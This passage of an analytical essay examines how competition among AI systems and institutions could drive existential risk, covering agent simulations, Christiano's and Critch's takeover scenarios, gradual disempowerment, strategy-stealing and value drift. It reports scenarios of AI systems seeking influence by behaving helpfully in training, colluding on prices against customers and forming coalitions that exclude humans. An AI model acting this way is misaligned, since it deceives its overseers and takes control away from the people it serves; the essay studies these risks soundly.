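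The rules explain part of this. Newborns usually needed food from a parent to survive, and the selfish type by definition gave its children none. Hunting also worked better in groups. With only eight agents at the start, a little bad luck could also wipe out a type.

Other conditions can reverse the result. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple rule-following agents did better as altruists when resources were scarce and better as egoists when resources were plentiful. Societies of language models showed no consistent pattern, and some altruistic ones starved because they took too little food.

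Even where cooperation wins, it may not help people. All the cooperators in these simulations were AI agents helping other AI agents, which Hendrycks expects to happen anyway. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tian in which two AI sellers, guided by a third AI system, learned to coordinate their prices at their customers' expense.

### From the direction of change to a yearly risk

In these experiments, agents moved towards whatever the rules rewarded, and sometimes took on harmful traits along with the rewarded behaviour. The results don't support a general tendency towards selfishness. Selfishness spread most easily where groups were large and anonymous, and deception where nobody checked claims. If that holds outside the laboratory, we could partly predict the direction of change in a real market from what its customers can observe.

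It is much harder to say how fast the change would happen. Willis and colleagues say their method identifies where a population tends to settle, not how long it takes to get there. Their 2,000 generations would last 500 years if people reconsidered their choice of assistant every three months, but only about five and a half years if they did so every day. The rules also stay the same throughout each experiment. In reality, people who saw accuracy collapse or fraud spread could change what they paid for, and the danger over centuries would depend heavily on whether they did.

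None of the experiments includes anything like an existential catastrophe, so none can measure its hazard rate. Even a perfectly realistic simulation would have to run for a very long time to show that the risk was low. If each round stood for a year, and ten runs of 25 rounds passed without a catastrophe, those 250 years would give 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 1.2% a year, which adds up to about 70% per century. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 0.1% per century, the level at which Thorstad's calculations begin to give very large values, would take about 300,000 simulated years without a catastrophe.

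## Loss of human control through the economy, culture and the state

Competition could also cause people to lose control of their institutions, even if it doesn't make any AI system selfish. Companies and governments might hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better, until nobody could change what those institutions were doing.

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) told two stories of this kind. One, which he called "going out with a whimper", begins with the fact that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether Alice would help build the society Bob wants. A city can judge its police by the number of complaints, but while preventing crime reduces complaints, so does hiding failures or intimidating the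 people who complain. At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As society becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this for them, and they judge that AI by simple measures too. Meanwhile people get richer, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

In Christiano's other story, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence. To gain it, they perform well in training and behave helpfully afterwards. Then a war or a cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once, and people can't recover. This resembles Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI. The "whimper" story doesn't involve influence-seeking systems, but its AI still pursues something other than what people want. Christiano attributes both outcomes to a failure to align AI with people's intentions.

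Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that a process can matter more than the particular AI systems in it. He compares such a process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Critch calls the process robust because it is hard to disturb, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who does what.

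In Critch's main example, the "production web", companies adopt AI that manages staff better than human managers, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Countries with strict rules loosen them because countries with lax rules are booming. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In another version, AI replaces engineers before managers, but the outcome is the same. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or company wouldn't be enough, and that somebody also has to reduce the pressure to produce.

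The early steps are easy to believe because each company gains by taking them, but the ending is much harder, since governments that could see the oxygen running out would have a very strong reason to act. This story too involves some misalignment, because the companies' goals come from training, are opaque, and don't match what people want.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, turned such stories into a general argument. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society step by step, with no sudden seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit gives the core of the argument: civilisation serves people mostly because people are useful to it. Employers need workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers,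 and ideas spread only if people pay attention to them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, largely because they depend on people.
2. AI will take over most of the work that creates this dependence, because institutions that use it will outcompete the others.
3. Votes, purchases and property rights won't keep institutions serving people once the dependence has gone.
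4. When the economy, the state or culture stops serving people, it pulls the other two in the same direction.
5. People therefore lose influence, and eventually they can't get it back.

The last step matters because a temporary loss of influence wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

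*Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, supports the first step by noting that humanity has become richer, longer-lived and more numerous despite wars and pollution. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to a critic, adds that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and thinks this is because the governments needed them. But states also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom don't work. Pensioners vote, and workers expect to be old one day, so dependence on labour is only part of the explanation.

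The handover in the second step might feel like success at first. 80,000 Hours imagines politicians who win elections with AI advice and a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders, and their rivals copy them. Later in the scenario, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values while people still appeared to be doing the work.

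This step depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over tasks but displaced workers find other jobs. People in such an economy still earn wages, and the government still needs their taxes.

### A state that lives on taxes from AI firms

Suppose a country has a total income of 1,000, of which 600 is wages, and its government taxes all income at 35%. AI then doubles the total to 2,000 but reduces wages to 200. The largest company earns 20 before the change, and the largest AI company earns 540 after it. The government is considering a health and education programme that would cost 15 and raise wages by 10%.

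| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 350 | 700 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Extra revenue from the programme | 21 | 7 |
| Wage taxes lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | 21 (6% of revenue) | 7 (1%) |
| Taxes lost if the largest company leaves | 7 (2%) | 189 (27%) |

Before the change, the programme pays for itself. Afterwards it costs the government 8 more than it brings in, although the government can afford it more easily. Workers can no longer apply much pressure by striking, but one AI company can by threatening to leave. Nobody in the government has become hostile to the citizens, and voters can still insist on the programme. Its future depends on whether elections are enough to protect it without the financial incentive.

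*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live largely on oil. It claims that most of their citizens are in abject poverty, mainly because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government. A state can therefore keep people comfortable without giving them influence. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has given its citizens both. Dependence on citizens' labour may matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them, though Norway is not a full test of this because it still needs its workers.

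A country that imports its AI might not receive the revenue. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the lasting profits go abroad as licence fees to foreign owners. Taxes on companies, robots and computing largely miss these fees, and only a tax collected where the income arises, such as a digital services tax, reaches them. If 1,000 of the 2,000 in the example went abroad untaxed, the government's revenue would still be 350 even though production had doubled. The government would have no extra money to support people whose wages had fallen by two thirds.

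### Owners who no longer work

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that humans as a whole would lose economic power, because people who own enough capital don't need wages. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, which leaves them nothing to save. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income.

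Kulveit replies that owners would then depend more heavily on the state, which has to enforce their property rights. A co-author says this is riskier than today's arrangement because people who lose their savings can now live on their wages, but without wages they may never recover. If owners had even a 1% chance each year of losing everything to fraud or confiscation, about 40% of them would lose everything within 50 years.

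*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) raises the deeper problem of who would enforce the law once people had no leverage. The enforcer would be either another AI, which would have to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. Property rights therefore can't replace alignment, though they could help preserve human influence if AI systems were already inclined to respect them.

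Ownership is also very unequal. The same co-author noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated. He suggests that governments use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money that they must by law invest, spending only the returns. This would be more secure than a yearly payment. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud warns that people living on a basic income might become full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more.

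Owners have lost influence before. In the same interview, Duvenaud gives the examples of the English aristocracy, who owned the land but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and of kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's post objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what might happen otherwise. This is a good objection to the example of kings, whose history looks more like a series of takeovers, but it applies less to the aristocracy.

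### Advisers who would give a warning

If AI is aligned, powerful people could ask it where events are heading. Davidson points out that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. With truthful and extremely intelligent AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control. They would have a strong reason to prevent it and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

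But a warning doesn't remove a coordination failure. In the example of the five fishing villages, an honest adviser would tell each village that the stock was shrinking, but that the village would still gain two tonnes by cheating. Advisers would have to help the villages make an agreement and check that everyone kept it. Davidson expects AI to be good at this, but he describes how it could fail. One country's AI can't vouch for another's without inspecting its code and training data, and the other country may refuse because the inspector could pass on its secrets. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

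People may also prefer advisers who don't warn them. Another reply to Davidson points out that political leaders today regularly choose bad advisers. Davidson imagines companies that sell flattering AI and eventually come to believe its reassurances. He thinks this is possible but not very likely, because AI will have to be truthful on subjects where people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Duvenaud expects people to notice AI's biases but rely on it anyway, as they do with Wikipedia, because most will have no better source.

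Kulveit expects a government's AI adviser to serve the state as an institution. Ministers might then end up approving decisions they couldn't influence, much as the King approves what the British government does in his name. Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist an AI that served a president personally, because it would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why ministers wouldn't foresee their loss of influence and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's reply doesn't settle either question, although official aims are often vague enough to permit a good deal of drift.

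### Resistance and culture

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that all the feedback in their account makes matters worse, whereas in reality people who felt threatened would organise. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react in anticipation. Davidson adds that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond.

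Christiano is less hopeful about such resistance. He expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will mostly aim at the wrong targets, and that any country that slows down alone will fall behind. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that people who delegate decisions lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. Resistance would therefore probably work best early, while people still have those skills and can still strike, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

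Culture affects whether people want to resist. In the past, a culture that stopped its members from working or feeding themselves would have died out. If machines did the work, such a culture could survive, and ideas that harm people could spread further. Davidson considers this an excellent point but still expects people to reject harmful ideas, because people will be the paying audience and will tend to copy those who are visibly doing well.

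Kulveit answers that culture shapes what the audience wants. For example, he says, anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money can influence Elon Musk's thinking. A commenter doubts that AI would win merely by producing more content. If 1% of AI-generated content took humanity's side, it might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and people could choose the message they liked better.

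*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human control starts in culture, because people govern the economy and the state using values they get from culture. It treats social media as proof, claiming that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Research on these effects has produced much more mixed results.

Davidson also asks why the economy, the state and culture, which start out serving people, wouldn't keep one another doing so. Suppose automation costs people one point of influence, and every point lost causes a further loss of half a point elsewhere. The total loss is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 points. If every point lost causes a further loss of 0.9, the total is 10, and at 1 or more the losses continue until something else stops them. Gains in influence would multiply in the same way, so feedback can make a small push much larger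 but doesn't determine its direction. The fourth step therefore adds little unless the earlier ones are right. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks the push could also come from culture, if people became convinced that they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible.

### Whether this differs from misalignment

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He guesses that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

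Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument applies to AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. He accepts that it wouldn't apply to AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. This seems right, because an AI that runs a company perfectly for its owners can help make everybody else irrelevant, so most people could lose their influence even if every system obeyed its owner.

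The owners would lose control too only if they failed to coordinate or chose to give it up. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Rulers who refuse such a bargain may lose out to those who accept it. This is possible, but ordinary competition would not be enough to cause it, since an owner with an aligned AI could usually ask it to keep serving the owner's chosen heirs.

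The same co-author worries most that safe AI will perform much worse than unsafe AI. Companies would then use misaligned systems even if researchers had solved alignment, just as laboratories in a race may drop precautions they know how to take. The damage would come from misaligned systems that companies adopted because of competition. Further alignment research would help mainly by making safe systems cheaper or more capable.

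The argument thus gives much better reasons to expect most people to lose influence than to expect everyone to. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe if only most people lost influence depends on what the few who kept it did with the future and whether the rest could ever regain a say in it.

### Measuring the loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics, according to 80,000 Hours. An obvious measure is labour's share of national income. In the United States, this share fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, well before modern AI, so a further fall wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. The share also measures income rather than influence. People in the earlier example might receive generous payments from AI taxes and still have little say in how the country is run.

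*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for this, but users tended to rate conversations with such potential more highly. That supports the worry that markets reward what pleases people. But the study doesn't measure people's influence over institutions, which they can lack even when they understand their situation well.

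*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a score for human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). It acknowledges that the score depends on value judgments about which kinds of influence matter. It also acknowledges that the score does not measure how influence is divided among people, so a country where ten people decide everything could score as high as a democracy.

Data on delegation can also mislead. If a hospital's managers used to reject 5% of their AI's recommendations and now reject 0.1%, the AI may have improved, or the managers may have stopped checking. To find out, they could ask a colleague to slip in some clearly wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. They could also run the hospital without the AI for a day. If they failed both tests, they would have lost the ability to take back control, even though they still had the authority.

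## Whether good values are a handicap in long competition

If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, people would still be far worse workers than machines, but that alone needn't make their values powerless. A retired woman who owns a vineyard can pay others to tend it and spend the profits on music lessons for her grandchildren. The workers supply the labour, her values determine its purpose, and what she values is the children and their music. AI could separate these three much further. Machines could do all the work for people who couldn't compete for a single job, and those people could still decide what the work was for.

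A vineyard owner might lose her vineyard once she has no leverage except ownership. Even if her property is perfectly secure, she could still fall behind if she spends some of her profits on music while her neighbour puts all of his into buying land. He may eventually own most of the valley. Better alignment research wouldn't help her, because her disadvantage comes from what she wants and not from any difficulty in getting machines to do what she wants.

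This also differs from a coordination failure. If the two owners exhausted the soil by trying to outproduce each other, both would gain from an agreement to stop. Most of the traps in Alexander's essay on Moloch involve this kind of waste. But if the neighbour ends up with the valley because he wants land more than anything else, he has what he wanted, and she has little to offer him for holding back.

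### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reason to think that good values needn't lose is the assumption that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no inherent disadvantage. Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. For example, a company that wants to build cathedrals and one that wants to build casinos both need money, land and lawyers, so they can compete in the same way until they start building.

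The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow the same method, since an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Both players would then have to win, which is impossible. The proof relies on both players having the same moves open to them, which may not be true in other kinds of competition.

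Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such. Anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has grounds to survive, gather resources and defend them. For example, someone who wanted a universe full of happy people wouldn't spend everything on making people happy now while a rival filled the universe with copies of himself.

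History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals and most organisations follow more immediate drives instead of working backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiply are mostly those with a drive to multiply. People also can't pass on their values reliably, because children and new employees bring values of their own. He argues that if people could build AI that planned for the long term and gave its successors the same values, selection would no longer favour one set of long-term values over another.

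Christiano thinks selection would still favour patience. Suppose two investors start with the same amount and both earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough that her fortune grows by only 3% a year. After 500 years, the first has about 15,000 times as much as the second. Christiano concludes that people who care about the distant future will end up shaping it. He also thinks their wishes for it will be mostly altruistic, since people tend to think about distant times in moral terms.

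*The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) doubts that patience would help altruists in particular. Rich egoists invest in AI companies too, and an egoist who expected to live for a billion years would care about the far future as much as any altruist. If a patient altruist starts with 1% of the money, patient egoists have the rest, and all of it grows at 5%, the altruist still has 1% after 500 years. Tomasik therefore expects altruism to survive only as a minority value. But Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the world's value even with 1% of its resources, because hardly anyone else would be trying to. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

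### Strategies that good agents can't or won't copy

Moral constraints are the most familiar obstacle to copying a rival's methods. A negotiator who refuses to lie can't copy one who lies whenever it helps. How much this disadvantages the honest negotiator depends on how often liars get caught, since a reputation for honesty is also useful.

Sometimes the winning strategy destroys what the competitor wanted to protect. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Many hunter-gatherers copied the farmers, but this meant giving up the way of life they might have wanted to defend. Something similar could happen to political freedom. Liberal democracies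 have done well for about a century, which is too short to show that no crueller system could beat them.

Good agents may also have more to protect, such as human beings, who need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. A rival that doesn't care about anything so fragile can threaten humans and fight in ways that would make a planet uninhabitable.

Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whatever their merits. People can also leave the competition unintentionally by entrusting their money to an AI system that serves someone else's goals.

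Caution is also a disadvantage in competition. A group that stops to ask whether its space probes might contain minds that suffer will launch later than one that never considers the question. An AI that acts only on plans its owner can understand couldn't copy a strategy too complicated for any human. This handicap could affect careful owners quite soon, because keeping a human in charge of an AI often means asking it to explain itself.

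It's unclear whether a rival with none of these handicaps would ever exist with enough resources to matter. A dictator who lies freely may still have a population to feed and successors he doesn't trust. Competitive strength also depends on the setting, so a ruthless strategy that wins wars might lose customers. The strategy-stealing assumption is almost certainly false as a claim about every possible rival, but it could be roughly true of the rivals that good agents meet.

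### Agents that want only growth

The hardest rival to match would be one that wanted only to grow. In Hanson's account of a race to colonize the stars, colonists who hoped to enjoy what they reached would all gain from slowing down, if they could trust one another to do it. Agents that wanted only growth would have no such reason to slow down.

Suppose that burning up an entire galaxy makes the journey to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to use galaxies for something, even just making paperclips, would lose far more than it gained. Two such rivals would have good reason to agree not to do it. But an agent that wants only growth has no other use for the galaxy, so it loses nothing by burning it. It also wouldn't welcome arms control if it sees a bigger arsenal as a form of growth. It might accept a border if it would lose more territory than it gained in a war, but it wouldn't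 leave resources unburned on its own side for anyone's benefit.

At close to the speed of light, an agent 1% faster than its rivals would finish a journey of ten billion light-years about 100 million years before them. Good agents could keep up by burning galaxies too, but they would then have much less left to enjoy.

Good agents wouldn't have to burn everything, however. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies beyond a certain distance are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Once no reachable galaxies are left to claim, an agent that has other uses for galaxies gains nothing from more speed. If galaxies are spread evenly throughout the reachable region, about 27% of them are in the outermost tenth of its radius. Good agents could burn the nearer galaxies to launch probes at those outer ones and then stop. If they reached half of the outer galaxies first, they would keep about 14%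 of everything within reach. A peaceful, equal split would have given them 50%, so they would lose most of their share but not all of it.

The loss would be far smaller if burning galaxies for fuel added little speed. Good values alone needn't slow a probe much, since instructions to build something worthwhile at the end would be a tiny part of its cargo. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after travelling ten billion light-years. Chance delays on the way would matter much more, though in an endless universe even this handicap would eventually decide the race.

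### Waiting until the competition is over

The best hope for good values is that their holders compete as hard as anyone and enjoy the results later. Assadi knows of no earlier version of this argument than Carl Shulman's. If this strategy works, an agent's values don't affect whether it succeeds, so competition stops selecting among values. But the values would have to last until the competition ended, and their holders would then have to keep what they had won.

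Agents that wait a long time are exposed to value drift, which is unplanned change in the values that guide an agent, a lineage of agents or a society. Perfect copying doesn't prevent this if each generation of AI has a new design. Somebody has to check that the new system has the same values as the old one, which takes time. A commenter on Christiano's essay raised a related doubt, that AI systems built to plan ahead and keep their values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs.

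Suppose two lineages of AI start at the same size with the same values. The careful lineage checks every successor and grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation. The careless one skips the checks and doubles each generation, but 5% of its copies lose the original values each time. After 50 generations, the careless lineage is 13 times as large as the careful one. Only about 8% of its members still have the original values, so it has exactly as many members with those values as the careful lineage does, and its founder has gained nothing by skipping the checks. But the careful lineage is now only 7% of the combined population, and most of the rest have different values.

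Carelessness about successors' values doesn't help an agent spread its own, unless the agent is content with whatever its successors want. Such an agent can skip checking its successors without losing anything it cares about. Agents are probably most tempted to skip these checks when there is unclaimed territory to seize or a new type of mind to exploit, which is also when successors are hardest to check.

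Values that survive the wait still have to be defended afterwards, and their survival then depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers whom no farming society could reach until ships improved. They kept a way of life that had lost out to farming almost everywhere else, without having to outgrow other societies.

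Space may offer the same protection on a larger scale, because an attacker has to carry its forces over enormous distances. Suppose a slower coalition holds 20% of all resources and uses a tenth of them for defence. A rival that attacks with the other 80% has 40 times as much, so the coalition survives only if one unit of defence can stop 40 units of attack. If it can, being small and slow does the coalition no further harm. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely, and they will then need no defence against each other.

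Nobody knows whether defence will have such an advantage before then. The most efficient structures in space might be huge and too slow to dodge an incoming weapon. Distance also protects resources less well from a rival willing to destroy them than from one that wants to use them. Assadi leaves the question open, and adds that people would have to be willing to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future.

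### When competition produces good values

Competition may create good values as well as threaten them. In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge pointed out that human kindness evolved under severe competition. Affection helps allies stay together, curiosity helps animals learn, and anger leads people to punish cheats. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't, and Millidge thinks ideals such as honour, charity and liberalism developed largely because they help large groups cooperate.

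He also doubts that competition makes everything the same. A great many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that varies little from place to place. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. This is some reason to expect that no single strategy, even pure growth, would displace all the others.

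Millidge thinks that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AI systems might not meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can restrain any one member | One system might become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from working together | Both sides profit from a deal | Systems with one fixed goal each might have little to trade |
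| A risk of cheating | Groups develop norms to prevent it | Systems that can read one another's workings might not need the norms |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories would make cooperation easier |
| Communication | Partners can negotiate | Sharing internal states directly would also make cooperation easier |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow general rules, such as not stealing | Systems might work out each time whether stealing pays |

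Several changes in the last column would make AI systems better at cooperating but less like us. Millidge suggests that such systems might have a recognisable civilisation without having values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

Some who replied to Millidge's talk share Hendrycks's doubt that such cooperation would benefit people. AI systems could form friendships and coalitions that leave humans out, just as companies can trust one another and honour agreements without anyone caring about a company for its own sake.

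Another reply distinguishes caring about a friend from acting like one because it is useful. A child who has learned to ask their parents for lifts drops the habit soon after learning to drive. If an AI system's friendliness were a similar habit, the system could drop it just as easily once it stopped being useful. Humans evolved affection that outlasts its usefulness, partly because evolution couldn't produce animals that worked out what was useful in every new situation. Minds that can do this may not evolve the same lasting affection.

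In a further comment, the writer, apparently Millidge, accepts much of this, claiming only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, and agreeing that cooperation among AI systems needn't include people. That weaker claim seems right, but it makes the outcome depend on the conditions in the table. Of those, roughly equal power between humans and AI is the least likely to last.

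### How bad a fully competitive future would be

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, expects competition to keep changing values until our descendants, biological or artificial, want more descendants. Humans now reproduce because of a mix of evolved desires that they only partly understand. Hanson argues that in a varied and changing environment, a mind that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to get them more effectively. He argues that governments wouldn't prevent this, because even if a world democracy decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing it.

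Altruism has no special protection in this account. A person who builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants as a result helps everyone today, but leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges in later generations. Hanson calls the prediction one of the most disturbing he knows, though he has got used to it. He sees stopping evolution as the only way out, which would take a strong government over all of civilisation. He thinks this would risk slow decay and isn't worth it. He allows that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some stable conditions, though these could be hard to maintain.

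Christiano's patient altruists and Hanson's descendants would behave almost identically while the competition lasted, gathering resources, multiplying and defending what they had. Once it was safe to stop, the altruists would start making people happy, while the others would carry on as before. If stopping never became safe, the altruists' values would survive but have hardly any effect.

Some changes in values would be no great loss. If our descendants communicated only by text, they might lose interest in music and enjoy other arts instead. Competition has shaped life for about four billion years, and many of the resulting human lives seem well worth living. The evidence from animal lives is much less reassuring. Tomasik blames Darwinian competition for all the world's suffering so far. He is somewhat more hopeful about a future without such competition, but thinks suffering would probably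 continue.

A competitive future could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it were glad to be alive. Assadi points out that the best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one. The traits that help an agent compete only partly overlap with what makes a life good, so competition could permanently keep humanity from most of the value it could have achieved.

In the worst case, the economy might keep growing with no one left to enjoy it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warned that life could keep growing more complex while everything we value disappeared. Assadi describes an extreme example of Bostrom's in which digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete economically, much as whales lost their hind legs.

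Whether competition could eliminate consciousness depends on what consciousness is. Agents that wanted only growth would still have to design spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit one another, so competition would keep them intelligent. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, these agents would be too. But if consciousness is a separate feature that uses up resources, selection would tend to remove it. No accepted theory establishes which is true, and the loss might be hard to notice, because unconscious minds could still talk about having feelings if they had learned to do so from conscious ones.

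Consciousness alone wouldn't make such a future good. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Competition would favour whichever made them more productive.

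## Why the danger would continue, and how it might end by itself

Agents that want only growth might take thousands of years to push other values aside, while a careless laboratory could cause a disaster next spring. Both dangers come from competition, but it doesn't follow that both would last. To get from "competition is dangerous" to "competition will stay dangerous", one has to argue roughly as follows:

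1. Several competitors remain after any one success, such as building an aligned AI or surviving a reckless race.
2. New kinds of AI keep appearing.
3. One safe system doesn't stop other people from building unsafe ones.
4. When people get rid of a harmful trait that helps systems spread, competition favours it again the next time it turns up.
5. Nothing in the competition itself brings it to an end.
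6. Therefore the chance of catastrophe never gets close to zero.

Rivals have often caught up with a leader. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. An AI developer might stay ahead longer if its systems help it build better ones faster than anyone can copy them. Several competitors will probably remain for the next few years, but this is much less certain for the next few centuries.

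New kinds of AI will keep appearing for as long as the technology improves. The essay *The discount rate is not zero* argues that dangerous technology in general follows this pattern, as old threats linger, people invent new ones, and both become easier to obtain. An AI that is aligned at first may become misaligned later, so people would have to guard it indefinitely, as they guard nuclear weapons. The essay estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years on average, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.2% per century. One reader added that the danger grows with the number of people who could cause it. For example, twenty nuclear powers form 190 pairs that could go to war, compared with one pair for two powers.

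A safe AI system doesn't prevent someone else from building an unsafe one, just as a safe car doesn't prevent another company from selling a dangerous one. But unlike a car, a capable AI might be able to inspect other AI systems and stop the unsafe ones. Whether it could do this reliably is one of the main disagreements about how long the danger will last.

Harmful traits tend to come back as long as the conditions that favoured them persist. Developers can eliminate rule-bending agents by correcting enough of them each generation, but they have to keep checking for new ones. The work is more like weeding a garden than eradicating smallpox, which hasn't returned because no infected people were left to spread it. But if customers learned to recognise rule-bending and stopped paying for it, the trait would lose its advantage and developers could relax their checks.

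Even if the first five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Burglars, for example, keep trying new methods, and burglary persists, but it doesn't destroy towns. For the hazard to stay high, new threats must also remain capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and defences must not improve faster than the threats do. Most people would accept that competition will produce new threats, but it is harder to show that defenders will never get ahead of them.

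### Gradual dangers and ongoing ones

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example of an accumulative risk, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, faked media have destroyed public trust, and criminals can get into computer networks through household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

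A danger can be gradual without being ongoing. A ferry that crosses a rough strait every day faces an ongoing danger, because each crossing is a new risk, even if any accident would be over in minutes. A slow loss of human control that ends in permanent disempowerment is more like a leak that takes a week to sink a ship. It could take a century, but it would happen only once, because afterwards people would have little left to lose.

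Accumulative risk can take either form. Suppose a shock as serious as the cyberattack Kasirzadeh describes has a 10% chance of happening each year, and would cause permanent collapse 1% of the time in a healthy society and 30% of the time in a badly weakened one. The yearly chance of permanent collapse then rises from 0.1% to 3% as the damage builds up. If people can repair the damage, that chance falls again, and the danger could come and go for centuries. Otherwise, the chance keeps rising until society collapses.

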